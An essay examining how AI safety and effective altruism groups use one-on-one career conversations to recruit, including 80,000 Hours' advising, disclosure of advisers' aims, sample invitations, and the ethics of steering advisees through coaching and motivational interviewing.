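# One-on-One Career Conversations as a Way of Recruiting for AI Safety

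## What these conversations are and who holds them

A one-on-one career conversation is a planned private talk, usually 30 to 60 minutes long, in which a student organiser or a professional adviser helps someone decide what work to do. Groups that worry about the risks of artificial intelligence hold many of them, partly to help people plan and partly to bring more people into AI safety. A typical case begins at a university societies' fair, where a second-year computer science student gives an AI safety group her email address and ticks a box to say she would like a chat. A few days later, a member of the group's committee suggests talking about her career over coffee. She goes for advice and will probably get some, but the committee member would also like her to join the group's reading course and, some years from now, to work on AI safety.

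AI safety means research, policy and supporting work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The committee member is an organiser, meaning someone (often a student) who runs a local or university group and invites people to one-on-ones. An adviser gives career advice for an organisation such as the non-profit 80,000 Hours. An organiser who gives career advice over coffee is also an adviser during that conversation. The advisee is the person receiving the advice.

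Many of the customs around these conversations come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Many AI safety groups grew out of EA groups. EA's characteristic exercise is cause prioritisation, or comparing the world's problems to decide which are most worth working on. A student who came to ask about internships may therefore spend half the hour discussing whether pandemics matter more than poverty.

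### Three kinds of one-on-one

In a 2018 guide for the local group EA Oxford, Huw Thomas distinguished two kinds of one-on-one by their aims. The introductory one-on-one is a newcomer's first with anyone in the group. It is mainly meant to offer a friendly face, but the organiser also tries to find suitable reading and events and clear up misconceptions. Half an hour is usually enough. Thomas favours such talks because a newcomer's first impression of a movement otherwise depends on who happens to stand next to them at a social.

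The mentoring one-on-one is for someone who has already had that first talk or taken a discussion group, and it often lasts an hour. The organiser arrives with a goal, finds out what the person has read and which arguments they have not yet come across, and agrees on a next step with them. The organiser also acts as what Thomas calls a commitment mechanism, because an advisee who has agreed to meet in a few weeks to discuss a particular book has a reason to read it.

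Cause prioritisation is the main subject of the mentoring talk, and Thomas gives two reasons for discussing it first. One is an argument from 80,000 Hours that some problems are 100 or 1,000 times more pressing than those people often focus on. He links to a counterargument and claims only that the choice of cause could matter a great deal. The other reason is that people find it harder and more painful to change a belief once they have built plans on it. So he and his colleagues generally did not bring up careers in these talks unless the person seemed to have thought a fair amount about causes already.

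A career one-on-one is about the advisee's working life from the start. 80,000 Hours' calls are the best-known example. In *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, the organisation offers to review an advisee's options, suggest next steps and introduce them to experts and hiring managers. Student organisers can rarely match the introductions. In *Talk through what's happening in AI*, a page from late 2026, the staff put the number for the previous year at more than 1,500.

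In practice, these types overlap. The student from the stall accepted an invitation to talk about her career, but the organiser sees it as an introductory talk, and it may turn into a mentoring one if she mentions that she has read a book on AI risk. She can't easily tell which aim the organiser has in mind.

### Why groups value the format

Thomas lists seven aims for a one-on-one: information, motivation, community, signposting (pointing people to the right reading), support, recruiting, and practice for the organiser in explaining complicated ideas. By recruiting he means finding good candidates for the committee or a community project, not filling jobs in AI safety, and he says this is easier when organisers know their members personally. But he also describes a "funnel", and argues that getting some people all the way through it matters more than moving everyone one stage along. On that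 view, most of the other six aims also serve recruiting in a wider sense, since motivation and signposting help people move through the funnel.

The main argument for one-on-one conversations over lectures or leaflets is that an organiser can answer each person's own objection. A student who fears she is too weak at mathematics for AI safety needs a different reply from one who thinks the whole worry is science fiction, but in a lecture both hear the same thing. Thomas argues that talking in person lets the organiser address concerns as they come up, before the person goes home still confused.

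Thomas reports that people are far more likely to come to events if they already have bonds with other members, though he labels this as anecdotal. Jessica McCurdy, who wrote down the Centre for Effective Altruism's advice to new university organisers, says that choosing a career is a huge decision and talking about one's deepest values is hard, and that both are easier among friends.

One-on-ones also help an organiser find out who is serious. McCurdy thinks that someone who dedicates their career to a carefully chosen cause is likely to have orders of magnitude more impact than someone who only redirects some donations. She therefore tells organisers to hold many one-on-ones with their most engaged members and to divide their time roughly in proportion to impact. If the differences between people are that large, it is worth spending an hour to find out who might change career. Professional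 recruiters in the field work on the same assumption with better tools. Headhunters at 80,000 Hours search a database of more than 16,000 candidates, according to Lucia De Santis in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*.

This rests largely on organisers' impressions. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that helps students found new groups, cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common career influence. The survey is some evidence that groups bring people into the field, but weaker evidence that one-on-ones do, because the respondents had all ended up in the field and a group also offers courses, friends and free meals.

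### From effective altruism to AI safety

In 2018 AI was one subject among many. The reading that Thomas suggested sending after a talk covered global health, farmed and wild animals, biotechnology and AI, and his group lent out books including Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He expected most people who came to a mentoring talk to already accept the case for cost-effective global health work. The common "sticking points" were animal welfare and the long-term future, which included AI. The phrase suggests that he hoped people would reach particular conclusions, even though he also warned organisers against lecturing people and pushing ideas.

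AI safety groups have since become a separate network with its own funding. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, announced that Kairos would take over funding most university AI safety groups. Kairos is an organisation that started in 2024 to bring more people into the field. Open Philanthropy had already passed its funding of EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Kairos reported in 2026 that its programme for group organisers had grown from 15 people a semester to over 100, and that Coefficient Giving had granted it $50 million for two years.

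In July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative counted AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. Its founders believe that capable students at the other 63 would start one if somebody asked. They are collecting referrals, offering 20-minute introductory calls and trying to convince the people they find to start groups. One-on-one conversations are thus also a way to recruit organisers, who will go on to hold such conversations themselves.

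80,000 Hours has moved in the same direction. It had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, and in early 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that its proactive effort would go towards helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The staff argued that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that laws and norms for it were still open to influence, and that few people were working on the risks. They called the decision a bet, and said they did not think everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

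The change meant that 80,000 Hours would do little or no new research on careers outside AI-related causes and less to build the EA community. It pointed to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as organisations that could help people with other interests. The advising team had less to change because, as 80,000 Hours noted, its advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in reducing risks from AI. The service was therefore not entirely neutral between causes even in 2023.

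### Who offers the calls in 2026

*Advisors*, a directory of free guidance calls for people who want to contribute to AI safety, had 22 entries when its editors updated it on 16 March 2026. They marked 19 as active and three as inactive. One of the inactive entries is Arkose, which held calls with machine learning professionals until June 2025. Many of the active entries serve a narrow group, such as British civil servants, management consultants or researchers with a legal question. A newcomer is more likely to come across one of the following.

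80,000 Hours is the largest specialist service for which figures exist, and its calls are free because donors pay for them. By late November 2026, it reported having spoken with over 8,000 people. At the time, it was focusing on people who could make a big difference soon, which often meant those with at least five years of work experience, but it still invited students to apply.

Successif advises experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety or governance. Like 80,000 Hours, it narrowed its scope, announcing in *Join our AI program* that it would keep one-on-one sessions mainly for people in its AI programme and might refer others elsewhere. Its *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 people, an average of about two each. The service was evidently running in February 2026, when Successif advertised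 in *Application Scorer* for a contractor at $30 an hour to grade incoming applications.

AI Safety Quest is a volunteer organisation that directs people to resources and communities. *Advisors* listed it as active in March 2026, and *Volunteer projects* listed it as looking for a webmaster that spring.

Probably Good is also active but has a broader purpose. *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with career advisers, describes it as a non-profit that helps people build careers "that are good for them and good for the world". It still has links to the other providers. In *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*, its staff thanked 80,000 Hours for helping to shape the programme and asked readers to tell others about it. One university organiser asked whether they could advise everyone who finished an introductory course, which at the University of Chicago meant around 13 people a quarter.

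University groups probably hold more of these conversations than any of the advising services do, but no one keeps a central record of them. If each of the roughly 100 organisers whom Kairos supports held ten a semester, they would hold 2,000 a year, which is more than 80,000 Hours held in any year from 2020 to 2024. Ten is a guess, but the estimate suggests that an undergraduate's adviser is typically another student.

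There are good numbers for 80,000 Hours itself, from its review of the period from 2023 to mid-2025. The last column is a ratio and only a rough guide to an applicant's chances, since some people apply in one year and have their conversation in the next, and some apply more than once.

| Year | Advising applications | Calls held | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
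| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

Applications grew about tenfold in four years, while calls grew less than fivefold, with almost all of that growth happening by 2022. 80,000 Hours named staffing as the main limit. It had raised its bar for accepting applicants, which cut calls by about 20%, and had begun offering calls to talented people who had not applied but could contribute to AI safety soon. It expected to hold about 1,400 calls in 2025. According to its *Half-year update* for the end of that year, its four advisers were aiming for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about 1,200 a year.

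The organisation has responded to the shortage partly by hiring and partly by automating. In September 2026, its developer JP Addison introduced an AI career adviser in 80,000 Hours' *AI uplift for careers*. Anyone can use it without applying. In Addison's experience, users who ask for help finding a job in animal welfare get that help. Users who ask which cause to prioritise will hear about AI safety, though they can discuss the question with the program.

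The human advisers are in much the same position. In *Open position*, a 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours says it wants advisees to leave a call with concrete next steps and a clearer picture of where they are trying to go. It also tells candidates that "the goal is often to change how someone thinks about a problem". McCurdy tells student organisers that their role is to "empower and enable talent, not to evangelize or persuade", but in the same document she urges them to concentrate on the people most likely to act on EA ideas.

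An adviser who believes that AI safety is the most important work in the world may feel no conflict between helping a student and recruiting her, because the two seem like the same thing. For some students they will be. Another student might do better, by her own standards, as a doctor or a teacher, but the person best placed to tell her so hopes she will choose AI safety.

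## Choosing whom to invite and saying what the conversation is for

The organiser has decided that the student from the fair is worth half an hour before they meet for coffee, but the student knows only what the organiser told her in the invitation. If the organiser mentioned careers but not what the group hopes the student will do, she can't allow for that hope when she weighs the advice.

### How people reach an adviser

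Some people apply for a conversation, some follow a group's recommendation, and some answer a message from an adviser who picked them out for their skills.

Anyone can apply for advising at 80,000 Hours, and the form takes about ten minutes. An automated system makes the first assessment, using criteria the staff developed from more than 20,000 applications reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. If the staff are highly confident that the system's decision matches their own judgement, they may let it stand without further human review. Applicants usually hear back within about two weeks and can ask for a second look by email. In November 2025 the advising page, *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, called the system "an AI system", but further down the staff told rejected applicants that they read every application individually. By September 2026 the staff had made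 the page more accurate by removing that assurance, but they had also changed "AI" to "automated", which is slightly less clear.

A referral carries more weight than a web form because the student knows the person making it. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, wrote in a forum comment on 80,000 Hours and Bowerman's *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that his group asked participants at the end of each introductory course to take some time to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours. Another organiser, posting as akash, had made career one-on-ones a compulsory part of their group's introductory programme. The student first has a casual chat, and later spends up to an hour with a mentor of her choice, working through a sheet adapted from 80,000 Hours. She can hardly refuse a compulsory conversation, so she depends more on what the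 mentor tells her about it.

Direct outreach begins with the adviser's purpose. 80,000 Hours already offers calls to some people who never applied, and its 2026 advertisement for advisers invites candidates to take charge of setting the bar and of finding people through partnerships, targeted advertising and events. It also mentions an experiment with advising aimed at "finding and pitching potential founders". The headhunting team also wants to reach more people. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* reports that about half the people hired in searches the team ran were never in its database, so the staff want partnerships with fellowships that could supply more names.

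An applicant usually comes with a question, but a machine learning engineer who gets an unsolicited message may not have one, so the conversation can easily become only about the adviser's aims. The engineer needs to know why the adviser wrote to him in particular.

### Whom advisers choose

80,000 Hours looks for people who make social impact a main career goal, take an analytical approach to it and could excel in a challenging career. It also wants applicants to have some familiarity with its ideas, and suggests reading its career guide or a book such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, listening to a ten-part podcast series, or taking an EA course. Its rule of thumb is that applying might be worthwhile for someone who has done at least one of these and found that the ideas resonated. This probably makes for better calls, because advisers don't have to start by explaining EA, but it also filters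 out many of the people most likely to disagree with them.

Interest in AI is a separate criterion. In March 2025 Huon Porteous, who then ran the advising team, told student organisers that the team still planned to talk to people considering any of its top problems, including animal welfare, but would apply a higher bar to applicants who were not mainly interested in AI. The 2026 advertisement describes the people in these calls as mostly working towards AI safety, with a smaller share in biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas.

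80,000 Hours says it wants to work with "the people we can most help to have a great impact", which combines how much a person would gain from advice with how much the world would gain. These can differ. A student set on animal welfare might gain as much from an hour's advice as one set on AI. If 80,000 Hours turns her down because it expects her hour to do less for the world, that is a reasonable use of scarce staff, but she can't infer anything about her prospects from it. Rejected applicants do not always take it that way. Porteous had failed to get a call when he was a student organiser, and he recalled that some of the rejections he received while looking for impactful work "sapped all the momentum" from his search.

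Student groups face a harder choice, because the people easiest for them to reach are years from a job. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), written by an attendee after an organisers' workshop in Berkeley, recommends favouring graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a meaningful difference within two to three years. "Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. The piece cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts imply a 50% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to do 99% of the jobs now done entirely remotely. It argues that AI systems will then do the safety research and human researchers will be largely obsolete, so a first-year student who still needs a degree and a doctorate would be too late to contribute.

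Because of the deadline, the advice to organisers is to send graduate students relevant papers, visit professors' office hours if they don't answer emails, and run selective courses and small gatherings instead of large events. If a technically skilled student can't contribute to technical research within three years, the organiser should consider pointing her towards governance, where there is less earlier work to catch up on. Organisers who already do useful research should also guard their own time. One commenter regretted many of the hours spent starting an AI safety club and thought direct work had achieved much more.

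Another commenter accepted the short window but doubted the conclusion. This person argued that people without much experience in AI safety have often done some of the best work in the field, so with two years to go, an undergraduate may often look more promising than a graduate student. The author found this encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve. The disagreement depends on how long past contributors had spent in the field before their first good result, which someone could check, but neither of them gave figures.

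The advice also goes out of date quickly. Two to three years from early 2025 is early 2027 to early 2028, so a group that kept to those dates would by now have little reason to invite a first-year. The author acknowledged that timelines could be longer and gave that as one reason to keep groups running. But if the forecast is wrong, the student loses the most, because she may have given up longer training that would have served her better. An organiser who uses such a forecast to choose or advise people should tell them, so that they can decide whether they believe it.

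### What applicants knew about 80,000 Hours

Disclosure means telling the advisee, before it matters, what the adviser hopes for, who pays for the conversation and what the adviser will record. In 2024 several people in EA publicly argued about whether 80,000 Hours had disclosed enough.

Joel Tan, who runs the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, wrote the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (2024) for Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors that wanted to know which projects supporting EA had too much money and which had too little. Some of the people he interviewed criticized 80,000 Hours, and the report repeated a complaint that the organization misled the community by presenting itself as neutral between causes while working almost exclusively on AI.

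Arden Koehler, who worked on the 80,000 Hours website, replied in the comments that the organisation was "cause neutral, but not cause agnostic". She meant that it tried to choose whichever problems offered the most impact, with no prior commitment to any of them, but did have opinions about which those were. She thought AI took up most of the effort in some programmes, but not nearly all of the organisation's work. The staff had also published their ranking of problems on one of the site's most popular pages.

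Tan proposed asking instead whether an average member of the EA community who looked at the job board or signed up for career advice would understand that 80,000 Hours would prefer them to prioritise AGI. He wasn't sure they would. When Jamie Harris, who ran a talent-search organisation, asked what better practice would look like, Tan suggested stating the preferred cause up front and repeating the caveat when people apply.

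Harris thought 80,000 Hours already did the first of these. Its problems page ranked AI first, pandemics second and nuclear war third, and its advising page said the service was most helpful to people interested in the problems the staff thought most pressing. Adding a warning when people applied seemed to him close to asking them whether they really wanted the call.

Tan then went through the site as a newcomer might. He found that the front page didn't mention AGI as the focus. Readers of "Start here" had to read 22 paragraphs before learning that 80,000 Hours put existential risks (those that could end humanity or ruin its future) above other causes. The relevant line on the advising page was in the questions at the bottom and referred only to "pressing problems". Tan himself had been reading Peter Singer for two decades and had pledged part of his income to charity since 2014, but he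 hadn't realised how much 80,000 Hours focused on AGI until he took a job in the movement. He expected newcomers applying for calls not to realise how strongly advisers would sell them on it.

Harris then said where he suspected the real disagreement lay. He didn't necessarily think it was bad for a casual reader to miss the focus on AGI, as long as the career guide still helped that reader. He would worry if a service withheld useful guidance until it had delivered a sales pitch, or hid its aims until the person was on the call and then argued for a cause unasked. He didn't believe 80,000 Hours did either.

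All three accepted that the ranking existed and was public, but they disagreed about what the organisation owes to someone who hasn't seen it. Suppose a student finishes the career guide with a good plan and no idea that its publisher would rather she worked on AI. Tan would say the organisation has failed her, though by Harris's test it may have done its job. Tan and Harris were closer on calls. Harris agreed that a surprise pitch would be wrong, and they differed mainly on whether applicants would get one. A survey of applicants could have answered that, but none of the three cited one.

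Tan's test is better for a private conversation. A reader can close an article, but an advisee has handed over her work history and is facing someone who can answer every doubt she raises. Harris's test also depends on somebody judging whether the advice helped, and an adviser who thinks AI is the most important problem will tend to count everyone who moves into the field as helped.

A former donor, who with his wife had been among the largest funders of 80,000 Hours from 2014 to 2018, raised a further doubt in the comments on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*. He accepted that individual staff might be open to changing their minds about causes, but expected that someone who came to think AI less important would leave and the organisation would carry on as before. Koehler, speaking for herself, called it a good question and said she wanted to think about it more.

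The donor illustrated the harm with an invented character, Bob, who is doing well in a cause that many in EA consider a top priority. Bob defers to what looks like a consensus, communicated through 80,000 Hours, and moves to an AI job that suits him less. Later he can't say how his work improves anything. The donor said he was meeting more and more people like Bob, though he acknowledged that his circles might be unusual. With disclosure, Bob would have known that he was hearing one organisation's opinion, though he might still have changed jobs.

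*Update on cause area focus working group* reports a small survey in which people who help to run EA projects disagreed significantly over whether 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on the long-term future and existential risk.

The advising page has moved toward Tan's position. Since at least November 2025, 80,000 Hours has said there that it can best help people who are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress and who hope to work on a pressing problem, "especially mitigating risks from AI". The selection criteria repeat the phrase. An applicant who reads the page with ordinary care will learn which problem the staff favour.

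The page doesn't mention that applicants with interests other than AI face a higher bar, which Porteous explained in a forum thread for organisers. It also doesn't mention that changing an advisee's mind is often one of the adviser's goals, although the job advertisement does. The form, as Porteous described it in 2025, has only two substantive questions: which problems the applicant thinks most pressing, and which careers she is considering. The first would be a natural place to explain how her answer affects her chances. Without that explanation, a shrewd applicant can guess from the page that she should sound keen on AI, but others will write "animal welfare" without knowing that it lowers their chances.

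The page is vaguer about money. 80,000 Hours writes that its donors see the calls as "an opportunity for impact", but doesn't name them. In 2024 Tan identified Open Philanthropy as the main funder, and noted that all its recent grants to 80,000 Hours had come from the team that builds capacity for dealing with global catastrophic risks. The funder appears on the page under its new name, Coefficient Giving, but only as one of the places where former advisees work. An advisee doesn't need to see the accounts, but if the money came from people who hope she will work on catastrophic risks, knowing that would help her judge the advice.

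### Passing a student on to someone else

The change of focus in 2025 was awkward for student organisers, who had been vouching for the service. Birnbaum wrote that he and his colleagues had already felt somewhat uncomfortable presenting 80,000 Hours as very good for advice on all types of EA careers while knowing how far it leaned towards AI. He expected they would probably stop sending newcomers there. Nick Laing, who works in global health, thought that referring someone to a service that now steered everyone towards AI felt like "a bit of a bait and switch". The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda considered the announcement a substantial improvement. He argued that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice led, being honest about them was far better than only appearing open.

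Their complaints are compatible. Laing objected to losing a broad service that groups could trust, and Nanda doubted that it had been as broad as it looked. A commenter named Jason added that an adviser must first decide how much to influence the advisee, if at all. Most therapists keep their opinions to themselves, and people don't consider this dishonest because therapists also try not to act on those opinions. An adviser can likewise withhold an opinion and follow the advisee's lead, or state the opinion and argue for it. The problem arises when an adviser intends to persuade the advisee but appears to be following their lead.

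The same month, an organiser asked about this in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80K advising*. One reply recommended the calls when a student already leans heavily towards AI, or when she is undecided but the organiser is fairly confident that AI might suit her and wants to "angle them in that direction". Either way, the organiser must tell the student that the advisers will discuss only AI careers.

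That last part was inaccurate, since Porteous explained in the same thread that his team still spoke to people about other problems. An organiser who repeated the warning would have scared off some students the advisers could have helped. Another reply suggested a better message, that 80,000 Hours can help students think about AGI-focused options and whether they would be a good fit, and that other options are worth considering too.

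The rule in that reply obliges the organiser to reveal what 80,000 Hours prefers, but even an accurate warning would leave out the organiser's own preference, which is the reason for the referral. Nudging an undecided student towards AI is a mild form of steering, which means leading an advisee to a conclusion the adviser chose beforehand. The organiser can disclose this preference by adding, "I'm suggesting them because I think you'd be good at AI safety and I'd like you to consider it." The student can then ask why the organiser thinks so, and the answer may be useful to her.

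If an organiser can't tell whether a student's plans are close enough to AI, the Centre for Effective Altruism's Groups Team, which supports university organisers, would suggest applying anyway because the form is short, with a caveat that rejection is more likely. Porteous likewise thought the ten-minute form was worth filling in for anyone interested in the listed problems who wasn't too worried about being turned down. The team also named other places to send people, including Animal Advocacy Careers, Probably Good, Magnify and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Offering several names is probably an organiser's easiest safeguard against any one adviser's leanings, because the student can compare advisers.

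### Two invitations to the same student

Suppose the organiser from the fair writes to the computer science student like this:

"It was lovely to meet you on Tuesday! I'd like to grab a coffee and hear about your career plans. We help lots of people find work with real impact."

Each sentence may be true, but together they only let her decide whether she has a free half hour and whether she liked the person at the stall. If she wants help finding a summer internship, she will reasonably assume she can get it here.

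A candid invitation is longer:

"Thanks for leaving your address at the AI safety stall. I'm a third-year, not a careers professional, but I'd be glad to talk about your plans over coffee. I think AI safety is the best thing most computer scientists could work on, so I'll probably try to interest you in it, and I'd be pleased if you joined our reading course. Our funding comes from Kairos, which wants to bring people into the field. I usually write a few notes afterwards, and you can ask me not to. If you mainly want an internship, I'll tell you what I know, though the careers service knows more."

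Now she can decline, or accept and set terms, perhaps asking for twenty minutes on internships and ten on AI. She might look up a critic of AI safety beforehand, or book an appointment with the careers service as well. When the organiser tells her that she would be wonderful at alignment research, she can discount the compliment a little, as she would from any recruiter. If she is already interested in AI, she will arrive with better questions.

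If the organiser gives this information in a message beforehand, the invitee can decline by not replying. Telling her at the café is better than not telling her at all, but by then she has crossed town and someone has bought her a coffee, so leaving would feel rude.

An invitation to someone chosen for their skills should also say why they were chosen. If it says "I read your paper on fault detection, and I think the method might be useful for monitoring AI systems", an engineer can assess that claim before replying, and may know at once that it is wrong.

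### What candour costs

Some people who would have accepted the vaguer message will decline. When 80,000 Hours changed its focus in 2025, Koehler wrote that it seemed plausible that putting AI first would shrink the audience. She thought the change was worthwhile because 80,000 Hours would be telling people what it believed, and because careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience could still achieve more. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, pointed out that the vaguer message has a drawback too, because visitors to the site may not quickly grasp how urgent the staff think AI is, which is what the staff most want them to know.

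A critic of the change who posts as zdgroff cited the EA Survey to give some idea of the size of the loss. About 30% of self-identified EAs in the survey said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. These were committed people guessing what they would have done, and they were asked about joining a movement, not accepting an invitation to coffee. Still, the figure makes it hard to believe that the loss is trivial.

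Losing some applicants matters less when many people apply. In 2024, 80,000 Hours had about seven applications for every call it held, so if a blunter page had put off a fifth of the applicants, there would still have been nearly six per call. Losing one person matters much more to a student group that gets four replies a term.

The best case for a vaguer invitation is the student who thinks AI risk is science fiction and would refuse a candid invitation, but would find the arguments convincing after half an hour. An organiser who believes those arguments will feel that she and the student have both lost something if they never talk. A group that only meets people already interested in AI safety will also hear fewer good objections. These are real losses, and they give organisers a reason to make their candid invitations more appealing. Adding "I'd especially like to hear why you think this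 is overblown" might bring in the sceptic without misleading her about the subject.

Hiding the purpose of the conversation doesn't work for long, because the student learns it as soon as the conversation starts or works it out afterwards. She may then doubt even the sound parts of the advice. She may also tell her friends, which matters because a student group draws most of its members from a few courses and halls. At Chicago, the organisers' unease alone threatened a steady source of applicants. On balance, a candid invitation seems worth the people it loses, though more clearly for a service with a waiting list than for a new group that few people attend.

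An organiser can check whether the invitation made the purpose clear by asking the student, in the first minute, what they thought the conversation would be about. If several students in a row say "internships", the invitation needs rewriting.

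## Choosing a format: coaching, counselling or organising

Coaches, counsellors and community organisers all hold private conversations, but they differ over who should set the goal. This matters when a student comes to talk about internships and the organiser had planned to talk about AI. A coach lets the student choose the goal, while a community organiser arrives with one. Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing decide case by case whether to favour an outcome, and they have thought hard about when doing so is wrong.

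### Coaching with the GROW model

The Local Career Advice Network's *Career 1-1 Framework & Techniques*, a guide for people who run EA groups, recommends the GROW coaching framework because it is simple and works for many kinds of call. GROW stands for goal, reality, obstacles and options, and way forward.

The adviser begins by asking what would be most useful today and repeats the answer back to check it. The student's goal often becomes clear only as they talk, and pressing her to be specific too early can spoil the rapport. The adviser then asks about her present situation, including what she has tried and what is holding her up. Next they identify the obstacles and think of as many ways round them as they can. The adviser can make suggestions at this point but should, in the guide's words, "hold your advice lightly" and be content if she doesn't act on it. Advice should add to her options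 rather than reduce them. Finally, she decides what she will do and when, and they try to foresee what might stop her.

Suppose a student wants a summer internship. The organiser can mention an AI safety fellowship as one option. If it doesn't interest her, they can spend the rest of the half hour on other internships.

The drawback of coaching is that the student can only set a goal from what she already knows. If she has never heard of AI safety, she won't ask about it, and an organiser who follows her lead too strictly may never mention the most useful thing they know. The organiser can suggest it during the options step, as long as she remains free to turn it down.

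An adviser who cares about the answer will find it hard to leave the decision to the other person. The Local Career Advice Network wanted advisers to broaden the causes that people consider, though it warned that a member who wants concrete advice may get little from a talk about causes. Its guide includes notes from Alex HT, a mentor at a programme called Student Career Mentoring. Mentors there explained the arguments for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal to what people should do now, and accepted it if someone still disagreed after discussion. But Alex thought a lot of apparent disagreement came from people hearing longtermism presented badly. A mentor who believes this has a reason to keep explaining after a student has given her answer.

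Student Career Mentoring at least devoted one call in its series explicitly to problem areas, so the student knew when to expect the mentor's subject. An organiser from Geneva asked when an adviser should ask questions, give advice or challenge someone's views, which the guide lists as an open question.

### Motivational interviewing

The psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way of talking with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. *Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rollnick, 2023) defines it as a way of talking with people about change that strengthens their own motivation and commitment.

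Motivational interviewing is meant for people who have mixed feelings about making a change. A drinker who wants to cut down, for example, usually has reasons not to as well. The counsellor asks about the reasons for cutting down, follows up for more detail and includes them in summaries. When the drinker defends drinking, the counsellor responds with respect but doesn't pursue it. The method relies on a general tendency that Miller described in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (2012): people who argue for a position on something that matters to them, without feeling coerced, are likely to move towards it.

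Good listening alone does not seem to produce the effect. Miller and Rose (2013) reviewed the relevant trials in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance*. In one, with 509 heavy drinkers, motivational interviewing reduced drinking, but a version with an added review of the pros and cons did no better than the control condition. In a New Zealand trial, people with alcohol dependence had lower rates of heavy drinking six months after motivational interviewing, but those who had counselling with no attempt to influence them did no better than those who had only the usual treatment.

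Suppose an organiser tries the method on a student torn between AI safety and medicine. The organiser asks what draws her to AI, asks her to say more and sums up her answers warmly. When she mentions how much she enjoyed volunteering on a hospital ward, the organiser nods and goes back to AI. The student may leave with a firm intention and sincerely believe she reached it alone, even though the organiser chose which of her own reasons she spent the half hour discussing.

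Miller and Rollnick wrote in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (2009) that any change the method encourages must be in the person's own interest, not that of another person, service or organisation. They thought it unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or get people's consent to take part in research. Recruiting for AI safety is most like the research case, because a study may also do the world good and the person running it may sincerely believe in it. Miller recalled in *The evolution of motivational interviewing* (2023) that early trainees in their workshops seemed to be trying to "hoodwink" clients into changing. He and Rollnick later added compassion, a commitment to the client's best interests, to their account of the method, because some of its techniques can also serve the practitioner's own ends.

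Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, give reasons to doubt that it is enough for an organiser to believe a career in AI safety would be good for the student too. A well-meaning practitioner can be wrong about what is best for the client. They imagine a cancer specialist who steers a patient towards another round of chemotherapy when there is much against it, including from the patient's own point of view. They also reject the claim by the founders of motivational interviewing that the method has no basis for working unless the change fits the client's own goals or values. They argue that encouraging any remark that favours one choice may influence people and lead them to give too little weight to good reasons against it.

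Black and Forsberg accept some risk of manipulation when a counsellor encourages people with HIV to keep taking their medicine, because the benefit to the patient and to others is clear. An organiser has no comparable evidence that a particular student will do well in AI safety or be glad she chose it.

Steering can also happen by accident. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of motivational interviewing in veterinary practice, describes how a vet who prefers one treatment may unknowingly present the options selectively or signal approval. The review notes that the conversation may then seem collaborative to the pet's owner while the vet leads them to a choice. The risk can arise when vets have financial or professional incentives to recommend something. An organiser who must report recruits to a funder has a similar incentive.

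### When the counsellor should stay neutral

Equipoise is counsellors' term for deliberate neutrality about what a client chooses. Miller asks counsellors to decide consciously, for each goal, whether to steer the client. He steers a man who injects heroin and methamphetamine, but thinks it is none of his business to sway a couple who want help deciding whether to have children.

In a post on neutrality, UNC School of Medicine (2025) asks clinicians what they would do in more of Miller and Rollnick's test cases. In one, a woman is considering whether to enrol in a study that the clinician is running. For clinical trials in general, Miller (2013) says in *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?* that the proper ethical stance is neutrality, as it is for decisions about adopting children or donating a kidney.

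Choosing a career seems closer to these cases than to injecting drugs. A sensible person could go either way, the answer depends on what she wants from her life, and she will bear most of the consequences of a mistake. An organiser who fears a catastrophe from AI may feel that the stakes for everyone else change this. Miller reports that his colleague Terri Moyers tests such cases by asking whether a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet, and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, would be content for the counsellor to have no opinion. The waitress would surely object if the client were a drunk driver, but she would probably not mind a counsellor staying neutral between AI safety and medicine, since a student who becomes a doctor endangers nobody.

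Staying neutral takes effort. Charles Truax analysed transcripts of sessions by Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred counselling, and found that Rogers favoured some client statements over others, though Rogers believed he didn't. To avoid this, Miller recommends a decisional balance, in which the counsellor gives the pros and cons equal attention in questions, affirmations and summaries. An organiser who has asked three questions about the appeal of AI safety would ask three about the appeal of medicine. Miller and Rose think a counsellor can do this even while having an opinion about what would be best.

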